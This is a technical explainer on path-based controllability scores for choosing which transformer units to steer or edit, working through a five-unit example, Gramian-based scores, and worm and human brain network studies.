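# Path-based controllability scores for choosing which units of a neural network to steer or edit

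## What does it mean to steer or edit a network through chosen units?

A neural network is a large calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. Developers usually change a trained network's behaviour by training it further, which shifts many weights at once. Researchers have also tried finding the few internal parts on which a behaviour depends, such as refusing a request or recalling a fact, and acting only on those. A *unit* is any part of the network that they can act on separately.

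Steering or editing a network through chosen units requires selecting those units first, and a path-based controllability score helps with the selection. It ranks units by how strongly a change in each one affects later activity in the network, counting both the direct link to the target and every indirect route through other units. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an input can push a system toward a desired state. Much of the work on choosing units concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

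### Neurons, attention heads and features

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it, which means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it, which means adding a vector. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, give the update for pair $l$ as

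$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

where $h_{\text{attn}}$ and $h_{\text{ffn}}$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation.) At any depth, then, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. A contribution stays there until some later layer adds its negative.

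In the simplest kind of MLP, each neuron has two weight vectors. The network takes the dot product of the stream with the first vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get a single number, the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the second vector by that number and adds the product to the stream. The neuron's weights therefore fix the direction in which it writes, and only the amount varies from one text to the next.

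An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones, then adds a projection of the average to the stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can silence one without changing the others in that layer. But a head has no single value to adjust, because it usually works in 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

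Neurons and heads share an awkward property: many of them respond to several unrelated things. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask the reader to imagine a neuron that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and it is hard to see what turning such a neuron up would do. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that cuts across many of them. Features are an attempt to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the stream at one layer. It converts the stream vector $x$ into a much longer vector $a$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

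$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned constants. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The original model never computes $a$, so a feature writes to the stream only in the sense that the stream is approximately a sum of feature directions and a researcher can add more of a given direction.

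### Changing activations or changing weights

Steering changes a network's activations while it runs but leaves its weights as they are, so removing the intervention restores the original behaviour. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Researchers at the company found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the model processes a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

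The simplest form of steering is one addition, $h' = h + c\,\hat{w}_f$, where $h$ is the stream, $\hat{w}_f$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and $c$ is the dose, which can be large. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used doses of up to 1,000 in either direction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose stream had an average length of about 1,577 on their prompts.

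Editing changes the weights, so the new behaviour persists. Most of the research concerns facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses the example of Rome being located in Italy. An editor might want the model to name another country however the question is phrased, without changing its other knowledge or general quality. ROME, a widely used editing method, makes such a change by adding the product of one column and one row to a single weight matrix in a middle-layer MLP. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits individual neurons. It scores every neuron by its contribution to each token of the old answer, selects the top few, and adjusts only their weights, with a penalty for disturbing the model's other predictions.

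An MLP neuron adds a fixed direction in proportion to its activation, so rewriting that direction in the weights amounts to adding a steering vector that applies only when the neuron is active (*Scalpel and Brush*, 2026). A well-chosen neuron can therefore be used for either steering or editing.

### Measuring a unit's effect

To find out what a unit does, a researcher forces it to some other value and watches the output. Zhang and colleagues write the causal effect of a unit $o$ as

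$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o),$$

where $F$ is a number of interest, such as the logit of one token, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value $\tilde{o}$ by hand instead of letting the network compute it. The basic interventions differ in what they put in for $\tilde{o}$.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an older objection that zero is arbitrary. If a unit's activation is usually around 5, setting it to 0 may give later layers a value they never met in training, rather than turning the unit off. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many texts, which removes whatever varies between those texts and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another input.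 *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions, so the results can differ in a nonlinear network.

The same vector addition that steers a network can also be used to test a feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on features, treats comparing outputs before and after the addition as a direct measure of a feature's causal effect.

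Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for other units shows which of them carry the identity of the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about where something is, so units that handle only the language or the grammar show no effect, although ablation would have flagged them too.

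Copying a correct value into a unit during a wrong run tests whether the unit is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying a wrong value into it during a correct run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that a unit C produces the right answer only when units A and B both carry the right value. Correcting A alone in a wrong run does not restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in a correct run breaks it. If C produces the right answer when either A or B is right, correcting A restores the answer, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

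Real models contain arrangements of the second sort. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that do little until a researcher disables another head, and then take over its function. Citing *The Hydra Effect*, they put the compensation at about 0.7 of what the lost unit had supplied, so ablation would show only about 0.3 of the unit's normal contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the extreme case in an idealised model, in which patching any one of several redundant units flips a decision but ablating any one changes nothing.

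Despite these complications, any score should be judged against the measured effect of an intervention, because people who steer or edit a model need to know how its output will change. Zhang and colleagues observe that ablating a unit to diagnose it and ablating it to control the model are the same operation with different aims. A score calculated from weights or slopes predicts what such an operation will do. Intervening tests that prediction, but only for the prompts, replacement value and intervention strength that the researcher used.

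### A unit can be active without mattering

Mueller and colleagues warn that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without having any causal role in how the model uses it. A unit may respond to a concept without producing it, just as a smoke alarm responds to fire without causing it. Looking at which texts activate a unit is much easier than testing the unit's effects, but it doesn't show what the unit produces.

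In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared what activates a feature with how the feature affects the output in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that score highest when its direction is projected directly onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score is the rise in the listed tokens' probability, weighted by rank, when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and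 amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random brought no significant gain. The test somewhat favors the score, since both count the same 20 tokens, but it shows that a brief intervention predicts steering better than activity alone does.

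A unit may affect a model's output in a different way than its activity suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that activated most strongly on an AI's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at high strength brought the rate to zero, and at half that strength the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Only a minority of those Qwen samples were fully coherent, but steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 in the negative direction cleanly switched the model's voice to a collective "we".

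### Too many units to test

Measuring the effects of $N$ units one at a time takes on the order of $N$ runs of the model for every prompt, and $N$ is large. Elhage and colleagues say a typical MLP has four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream. A model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, and a stream of 10,000 dimensions would therefore have 3.84 million MLP neurons. Features are numerous even in small models. The SAEs that Arad and colleagues used on the smaller Gemma model have about 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers, or over 400,000 in all, and the team sampled 100 per layer.

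The 3.84 million neurons form more than seven trillion pairs, and $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible sets, so testing every combination is far harder than testing every neuron. But testing units one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are changed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three Qwen features that they could suppress individually, at the same dose, without harming unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe. When they suppressed all three at once, the recipes kept their sentence structure but had placeholder text instead of content. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 such completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the stream equally in random directions.

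Researchers rank units first and test them afterwards, using three kinds of ranking. Rankings by weight size choose the units with the largest weights, measured for instance by the length of a neuron's weight vector. Rankings by connections count a unit's links or add up their strengths, as *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) does for regions of the human brain. Path-based rankings measure a unit's influence through the rest of the network by multiplying the link strengths along each route and adding up the products, so a neuron with one modest link can rank high if that link leads to a unit that strongly affects the output.

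## How is a unit's influence added up over every path?

In an example network of five units (a, b, c, d and y), a researcher wants to change y and can change the activation of a or b. Unit a has a link of strength 2.0 to c and one of −0.1 to d. Unit b has a link of 0.5 to d and one of 0.3 to y. Unit c's only link is to y, with strength 0.1, and d's only link is to y, with strength 1.0. The units apply no nonlinear function, so each one adds up its weighted inputs, and raising a by 1 raises c by 2.0 and lowers d by 0.1.

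Units a and b have the same number of links, two each. Connection strength, the sum of the absolute weights on a unit's own links, is higher for a, at 2.1 against 0.8 for b. Adding up the paths to y reverses that ranking. From a, the route through c contributes 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the route through d contributes −0.1 × 1.0 = −0.1, which total 0.1. From b, the direct link contributes 0.3 and the route through d contributes 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, which total 0.8. A change at b therefore moves y eight times as far as the same change at a.

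### Powers of the link matrix

With more than a handful of units, nobody can list the paths by hand, but matrix multiplication does the bookkeeping. Let $A$ be a matrix in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from unit $j$ to unit $i$, or zero if there is no link. With the units in the order a, b, c, d, y, the example is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\2.0&0&0&0&0\\-0.1&0.5&0&0&0\\0&0.3&0.1&1.0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

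By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices,

$$(A^2)_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

Each term is the product of the weights of the two links on the path from $j$ to $k$ to $i$, and the sum runs over every middle unit $k$. If either link is missing, the term is zero. The entry of $A^2$ from a to y is therefore 0.1 × 2.0 + 1.0 × (−0.1) = 0.1, and the entry from b to y is 0.5. In the same way, $A^3$ sums over all three-link paths. *Indirect Influences* (Díaz, 2009) gives the general rule that an entry of the $m$-th power is the sum, over all paths of $m$ links, of the product of the weights along each path. The weights may be negative.

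Total influence is the sum over all lengths:

$$T=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To see why, multiply $I-A$ by $I+A+A^2+\dots+A^K$. Everything in the middle cancels and leaves $I-A^{K+1}$. If $A^{K+1}$ is zero, the long sum is exactly the inverse of $I-A$. Subtracting $I$ then removes the "path" of no links from each unit to itself.

In a feedforward network, $A^{K+1}$ does become zero. The units can be numbered so that every link runs from a lower number to a higher one. A path can then visit each unit only once, so among $n$ units no path has $n$ links, and $A^n=0$. The longest path in the example has two links, so $A^3=0$ and $T=A+A^2$. But if c had a link of 0.5 to itself, a signal could go around that loop any number of times before moving on. The contribution of the route through c would grow by a factor of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, raising unit a's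 influence on y from 0.1 to 0.3. With a self-link of 1 or more, the sum would not converge.

For a single target, nobody needs to invert a matrix. Write $t_j$ for the total influence of unit $j$ on y. Then

$$t_j=A_{yj}+\sum_k t_k A_{kj},$$

because every path from $j$ either goes straight to y or first takes a link to some unit $k$. Working backwards from y gives $t_d=1.0$ and $t_c=0.1$, then $t_b=0.3+1.0\times0.5=0.8$ and $t_a=0.1\times2.0+1.0\times(-0.1)=0.1$. This uses each link once. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units has $10^{30}$ paths from any one input to any one output, but only about nine million links between its hidden layers.

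Some methods give long paths less weight. Díaz compares several, including MICMAC, which keeps only one power of the matrix, typically the fourth or fifth. On the five-unit network it would give every unit a score of zero, since no path is that long. Díaz's own method multiplies the contribution of a $k$-link path by $\lambda^k/k!$, for some chosen $\lambda$, and rescales the result. With $\lambda=1$, unit a scores about 0.03 and unit b about 0.32, so the ratio of b's score to a's rises from eight to eleven. The discount is based on the premise that longer chains of influence matter less. That may be sensible where the link strengths are rough estimates, but a forward pass applies no such discount. A change that travels through ten units is multiplied only by the strengths of the links along the way, so the plain sum is the right one for a linear network.

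### Cancellation and the choice of target

Unit a scores low on y partly because its two routes push y in opposite directions. Replacing every weight with its absolute value before adding raises unit a's score from 0.1 to 0.3, while unit b's score stays at 0.8 because both of its routes are positive. The absolute sum is an upper limit, the influence unit a would have if both routes pushed y the same way. The signed sum measures how y changes when unit a changes and everything else is left to respond.

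A unit can therefore have a low signed total even when its routes are strong, and that total depends on both routes staying intact. Silencing d doubles a's influence on y to 0.2 and reduces b's from 0.8 to 0.3. A researcher who plans to change several units at once should recalculate the scores after each choice, or at least check the absolute sum as a warning.

The choice of target matters even more. If the researcher has no particular target and adds up each unit's total influence on all the others, unit a scores 2.0 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0, while b scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The links and the way of counting paths are the same as before, but a is now ahead because it has a large effect on c, even though c has hardly any effect on y.

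### The controllability Gramian

Control theory starts from a system that changes over time. In discrete steps,

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $u$ is the input that someone applies from outside, and $B$ says which nodes receive it. (A node here is the same thing as a unit.) The matrix $A$ is the same at every step. Push node $i$ once, by 1, and the system's state after $k$ steps is $A^k e_i$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The controllability Gramian for that node is

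$$W_i=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}A^k e_i e_i^\top (A^\top)^k .$$

The matrix's diagonal holds each node's squared response, added up over time. The off-diagonal entries hold the products of two nodes' responses, which show whether the two nodes move together.

Average controllability is the trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A push at a gives 1 at a, then 2.0 at c and −0.1 at d, then 0.1 at y. The squares are 1, 4, 0.01 and 0.01, for a total of 5.02, over 99% of which comes from a and c. A push at b gives 1 at b, then 0.5 at d and 0.3 at y, then another 0.5 at y, and the squares add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.59. The starting node adds 1 to every score, so leaving it out would not change the ranking.

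Karrer, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks*, explain that the quantity of interest was originally the average input energy needed to reach a target state, where "energy" means the sum of the squared inputs over time. That average depends on the trace of the *inverse* of the Gramian, which is hard to calculate when only a few nodes of a large system receive input, so researchers often use the trace of the Gramian itself instead. Although this substitute is still called a controllability score, Karrer and colleagues are clear that it measures how well a network amplifies and spreads an input, rather than how well someone can steer it to a chosen state.

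The example shows how much the two can differ. Pushing a always moves c and d in the ratio 2.0 to −0.1, so no sequence of pushes at a can raise c without also changing d at that step. Pushing a never moves b. The Gramian for a has the larger trace of the two, but its rank is only 3 in a five-node system, so it has no inverse and some states can't be reached with any amount of energy.

Restricting the Gramian to a target fixes the other problem, the weight it gives to nodes outside the target. The output Gramian is $CW_iC^\top$, where $C$ is a matrix that picks out the nodes of interest. If y is the only target, the output Gramian is a single number, 0.01 for a and 0.34 for b, so b again ranks higher.

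| Score | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 2 | 2 |
| Connection strength | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Total influence on y | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Absolute path sum to y | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average controllability, all nodes | 5.02 | 1.59 |
| Output Gramian for y | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Total influence on y, squared | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The last two rows agree for a but not for b. Both of a's paths to y have two links, so their contributions arrive at the same step and the Gramian adds them before squaring. Unit b's direct link delivers 0.3 after one step, and its indirect path delivers 0.5 after two. The Gramian squares these separately and adds the squares, which gives 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. A forward pass calculates y once from all its inputs, so b's contributions add up to 0.8 before squaring, which gives 0.64.

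The discrepancy becomes serious when the two routes have opposite signs. If b's direct link to y changes from 0.3 to −0.5, the routes cancel exactly, and changing b in a forward pass does nothing to y. But the output Gramian rises from 0.34 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so a ranking based on it would move b up even though b no longer affects y.

### Scores that share out a fixed amount of input

Average controllability looks at one node at a time. Sato and Terasaki (2022), in *Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems*, instead give every node an input of its own and ask how best to divide a fixed budget between them. Node $i$ receives a share $p_i$, the shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the combined Gramian is

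$$W(p)=\sum_i p_iW_i .$$

A node's score is its share in the best division. "Best" can mean two things.

The volumetric score maximises $\log\det W(p)$. The states that a controller can reach from zero with one unit of input energy form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det W(p)}$, so this score favours nodes that enlarge the set of reachable states. The average-energy score minimises $\mathrm{tr}(W(p)^{-1})$, which is proportional to the average energy needed to reach a random state at distance 1. Average controllability was a proxy for this quantity. The inverse exists here because inputs at some nodes can move the state in directions that inputs at other nodes cannot.

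On the five-unit network, using the discrete-time Gramians above, the volumetric score is about 0.40 for a, 0.28 for b, 0.32 for d, and zero for c and y. The average-energy score is about a third each for a, b and d. Neither score singles out b, because neither gives extra weight to y, the unit that matters here. Unit d scores well on both because an input there moves d and y equally.

Sato and Terasaki compared their scores with older ones on a random network of ten nodes. Node 7 had links to more nodes than any other, and both new scores ranked it first, at 0.361 (volumetric) and 0.237 (average-energy). An older average-energy measure, which takes nodes one at a time, ranked three nodes that influence only themselves joint first. It counts only the directions a node can reach, so when a node reaches almost nothing, no high-energy directions lower its score. The example demonstrates the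 older measure's flaw well, but a single ten-node graph, with the expected winner visible in the drawing, is a weak test of the new scores.

A score is useful for ranking only if the best division is unique. Sato and Terasaki proved that it is for stable systems, in which every disturbance dies away. Sato and Kawamura (2024), in *Uniqueness Analysis of Controllability Scores and Their Application to Brain Networks*, extended the result to any matrix $A$ and almost any time horizon (the period over which the Gramian adds up responses). They also proved that both scores become nearly uniform when the horizon is very short. This happens because, before anything has had time to spread, every node affects only itself, so all nodes look alike.

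The two criteria can disagree. On human brain networks, Sato and Kawamura found that the volumetric score had a correlation of 0.84 with average controllability, while the average-energy score had a correlation of −0.60. So there is no single way to rank units by "controllability", even when the network, the matrix and the Gramians are the same.

### Adding a target or a task

*Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (Sato, 2025) brings the target into the calculation by replacing each $W_i$ with its output Gramian. The target controllability score is the case in which the nodes that receive input are also the nodes of interest. Targeting changes the scores even in very small networks. In one three-node network with symmetric links, the ordinary volumetric score would be the same for every node, but when two of the nodes are targets, they score 0.40 and 0.60.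 In a second example, where the links in the two directions have equal size and opposite sign, both ordinary scores would again be uniform, but both target scores assign the whole score to one node.

The target score doesn't quite fit the problem of steering y through a or b, because the inputs and the target are different units. Including all three in the set gives a volumetric target score of 0.34 for a, 0.51 for b and 0.16 for y. Unit b scores highest, but a's score comes almost entirely from counting its own activation as a target. Sato's more general allocation score avoids this by letting the inputs and the targets differ. With a and b as inputs and y as the target, the combined Gramian is the single number $0.01p_a+0.34p_b$, and both criteria give the whole budget to b. With only one target variable, the optimal allocation always gives the whole budget to the input with the largest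 individual Gramian, or splits it arbitrarily among ties, so it doesn't rank the remaining inputs. A full ranking requires comparing the individual Gramians.

Sato (2026), in *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, keeps all the nodes in view but weights the directions in which the state might have to move. The score minimises

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(W(p)^{-1}M\big),\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\big[zz^\top\big],$$

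where $z$ is the difference between the desired final state and the state that the system would have reached without any input. A user needs only the mean and the covariance of $z$, not its full distribution. If all directions matter equally, $M$ is proportional to the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the ordinary average-energy score. On brain data, a task that called for activity in five chosen regions put exactly those five at the top, which is reassuring about the formula but not very surprising, as input to a region moves that region directly.

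The weighted score includes the energy needed to keep the rest of the state in place, while the output version does not. Suppose the task is to raise y by 1 and leave every other node at zero at the end, with inputs at b only. An input that has just reached d would leave d disturbed, so the controller can use only the two-step path, which delivers 0.5 per unit of input and therefore requires an input of 2 and an energy of 4. If d may end at any value, the controller can push b at two different moments, with one push arriving by the direct link and the other through d, and the energy falls to 1/0.34, or about 2.94. Someone who wants to change one answer without side effects may prefer the weighted score, but only if the rest of the state is worth keeping fixed.

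### From repeated steps to layers

All of these scores come from a theory with strong assumptions. Karrer and colleagues list linearity, no noise, and a matrix that doesn't change over time. Sato and Terasaki also require the matrix to be known. An infinite horizon requires stability as well, which in discrete time means every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Most of this literature uses continuous time, where an integral replaces the sum and stability means every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

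A feedforward network breaks the assumption of one fixed matrix, because each layer has its own weights. If layer $l$ multiplies its input by $A_l$, the influence of the first layer's inputs on the output of layer $L$ is the product

$$A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_2A_1,$$

and not a power of any one matrix. In the example, the first layer turns changes in a and b into changes in c and d, and the second turns those into a change in y:

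$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1.0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0\\-0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direct link from b to y skips a layer, so we have to add its 0.3 separately. Squaring the first layer's matrix would describe a different network that applies its first layer twice.

There are two ways to make the theory fit the network. One is to let the matrix change from step to step, and Sato notes that the task-weighted score extends naturally to linear systems of that kind. The other is to give every unit in every layer its own row and column in one large matrix, as in the five-by-five matrix above. The weights between layers then form blocks below the diagonal, and the formula $T=(I-A)^{-1}-I$ holds exactly, even with links that skip layers.

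Every eigenvalue of the large matrix is zero, so the system is always stable, but it can still amplify a change greatly. A chain of ten links of strength 2 multiplies a change by 1,024, and the sum is finite only because the chain ends. Karrer and colleagues stabilise brain networks by dividing $A$ by its largest eigenvalue plus a constant, usually 1, and then subtracting the identity matrix. With a constant of 1, the division leaves a feedforward network unchanged, and the subtraction gives a continuous-time system in which each unit's activation leaks away at a steady rate. Its average controllability is about 1.50 for a and 0.69 for b, the same order as before. Under a constant input, this system settles at $(I-A)^{-1}$ times the input. Total influence is therefore the lasting response to a steady input, whereas the Gramian measures the passing response to a single brief push.

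The steady version applies to a forward pass because the network computes y once and the researcher sets b once. Raising y by 1 takes a dose of 1/0.8 = 1.25 at b. Its square is about 1.56, well below the 2.94 calculated from the Gramian, because the effects of both routes now add together. In a strictly layered network, where no link skips a layer, all paths from a unit to the output have the same length, so the output Gramian equals the squared total influence. The two then rank units identically for a single output.

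Finite depth also biases any score that sums effects over all nodes. A unit in an early layer can affect many later units, while one in the last layer can affect almost none, so an untargeted score tends to favour early layers whether or not they matter to the output.

Network size is a further obstacle. Sato and Terasaki's algorithm took 73 seconds for 1,000 nodes, while a standard alternative had not finished after a day. But they call the usual exact method of calculating the Gramians impractical beyond about 1,000 nodes, and a large language model has millions of neurons. Sato offers a shortcut, which is to calculate the target score after deleting all the nodes outside the target set. The error bound is proportional to the strength of the links from the deleted nodes into the targets, so the shortcut suits networks where those links are weak. In the five-unit example, it would delete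 c and d and leave only the direct link from b to y. Unit a would then have no influence on y, and b's influence would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

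## When does a path-based ranking differ from counting connections or weights?

It is easy to invent a network, like the five-unit example, in which adding up paths reverses the ranking by connection strength. This may not happen in real networks. If units with strong connections nearly always have strong influence too, a researcher can skip the path sum and rank by weights. The evidence comes mostly from maps of nervous systems and from pruning, which means deleting parts of an artificial network to make it smaller. Researchers in both fields have calculated scores from the wiring, largely without looking at activations.

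### Driver nodes

Total influence and the Gramian both require the strength of every link, which researchers seldom know for a natural network. Structural controllability, a theory from the 1970s, requires only a list of the links. A network is structurally controllable from a set of nodes, called driver nodes, if inputs at those nodes can bring it to any state for almost every choice of link strengths.

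Liu and Barabási (2016) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that the original theory could check whether a network was controllable but offered no efficient way to find the smallest set of driver nodes. Treating the search as a matching problem provided one. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. In the largest possible matching, every node that no chosen link points to needs its own input. If there is no such node, one driver node is enough.

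In the five-unit network, the links from a to c, from b to d and from d to y form a largest matching. None of them points to a or b, so those two are the driver nodes. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so it can't show that b moves y eight times as far as a does. In any feedforward network, no link points to an input unit, so every input unit is automatically a driver node, and the result doesn't help a researcher choose which unit in the middle to act on.

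### Predicting which neurons a worm needs

The theory is more useful when the inputs and the target are fixed and the question is which units in between are necessary. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) studied this question in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*. *C. elegans* is a worm whose nervous system had been mapped cell by cell. It moves backward when touched at the front and forward when touched at the rear. Their network had 279 neurons and 95 muscles, with 2,194 directed synaptic connections between neurons and 1,028 gap junctions (electrical contacts that work in both directions). The touch-sensing neurons were the inputs and the muscles were the target.

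Checking for connections doesn't distinguish the neuron classes here, because whichever class the team deleted from the map, some route still led from the touch neurons to every muscle. So the team counted how many muscles the touch neurons could control *independently*. One neuron that feeds two muscles can only move them in a fixed ratio, just as a could only move c and d in a fixed ratio. Similarly, four neurons can control at most four muscles independently, however many they reach. The calculation uses a diagram derived from the network and finds the largest number of routes through it that share no node.

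In the intact worm, 89 of the 95 muscles were independently controllable. Yan and colleagues then deleted each of 103 neuron classes in turn and counted again. Only nine deletions lowered the count: the seven main classes of motor neuron, a class called AVA that passes signals to motor neurons, and a neuron called PDB. Taking the motor neurons as the target instead of the muscles added three classes, AVB, AVD and PVC. Earlier experiments had linked all twelve classes except PDB to movement.

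Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018) report in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, a follow-up by much of the same team, that PDB has very few synapses. A ranking by number of connections would therefore give little reason to pick it. PDB matters in the model because of its position as one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles. With all five neurons, five of the muscles are independently controllable. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but only through four neurons, so only four muscles are independently controllable.

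To test the prediction, the team killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and gave 35 others a sham operation. Worms usually make their deepest turns toward the belly side. In the controls, 81.9% of the deepest turns were toward that side, compared with 63.8% in the worms without PDB (P < 0.0005). Towlson and colleagues give the figures as 86% and 66%, a similar drop. Four measures of overall body bend also changed, but the evidence for those changes is weaker (P values between 0.015 and 0.043).

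The second, more specific prediction was that the six motor neurons of the DD class differ in their effect on muscle control, although biologists thought they had much the same pattern of connections. One group of 15 muscles receives independent signals from 13 motor neurons, and losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 cuts that to 12. The signals to another group of 16 muscles pass through 27 neurons, so losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 leaves 26, still more than the number of muscles. Yan and colleagues killed four of the six neurons, one per worm. Worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less while crawling forward, and worms without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change.

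The team made these predictions before the experiments, so the results are good evidence that paths through a network carry information that a count of connections lacks. However, the results don't directly compare the two rankings. Seven of the twelve classes are the main motor neurons, which any ranking would include because they connect directly to muscles. The new ablations covered only PDB and four DD neurons, too few to show how often counting connections would have done as well. In addition, the recorded worms were crawling freely on food, whereas the model described the response to touch.

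Towlson and colleagues name two classes of neurons, SMB and RIV, that the path-based analysis also missed, even though killing them clearly affects movement. Biologists had correctly predicted that RIV affects turning simply by looking at the wiring map, because it makes many synapses onto muscles on the belly side of the head.

Errors in the map seem to be a smaller problem. Most of the predictions held when the team randomly added or rewired up to 100 links, and when it deleted 420 weak ones, about 14% of the network. Removing all the gap junctions kept every original prediction and added several new ones, most of which other experiments support. The choice of target mattered more. Towlson and colleagues report that their results were hard to interpret when they looked for driver nodes among all the worm's neurons, and that they got useful predictions only after making the muscles the target.

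### Average controllability and connection strength in the human brain

Maps of the human brain are much coarser. Researchers divide the brain into regions and use MRI scans to estimate the strength of the nerve-fibre links between them. They often score each region by its average controllability, the trace of its controllability Gramian.

Patankar, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Path-dependent connectivity, not modularity, consistently predicts controllability of structural brain networks*, calculated average controllability for 234 brain regions, using three scans from each of eight people. They measured links in two ways, one that gave weights roughly following a bell curve and another, a count of traced fibres, that gave a fat-tailed distribution with a few very strong links. Average controllability had a correlation of 0.986 with connection strength (the sum of a region's link weights)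 in the first case and 0.984 in the second, so ranking regions by either measure would have given almost the same list.

The formula explains much of this. MRI cannot tell which way a link runs, so the matrix $A$ is symmetric, and the average controllability of node $i$ becomes

$$\sum_k (A^{2k})_{ii}=1+\sum_j A_{ij}^2+(A^4)_{ii}+\dots$$

The second term is the sum of the squares of the node's own link strengths, so it ignores the rest of the network. Later terms include the rest of the network, but researchers first scale down the matrix to keep the system stable, which weakens the contribution of long paths. If all links have the same weight, the sum of squares ranks nodes exactly as the plain sum does. Unequal weights can make the two rankings differ. For example, a node with four links of 0.4 has a higher connection strength than a node with one link of 1.0 (1.6 versus 1.0), but a lower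 sum of squares (0.64 versus 1.0).

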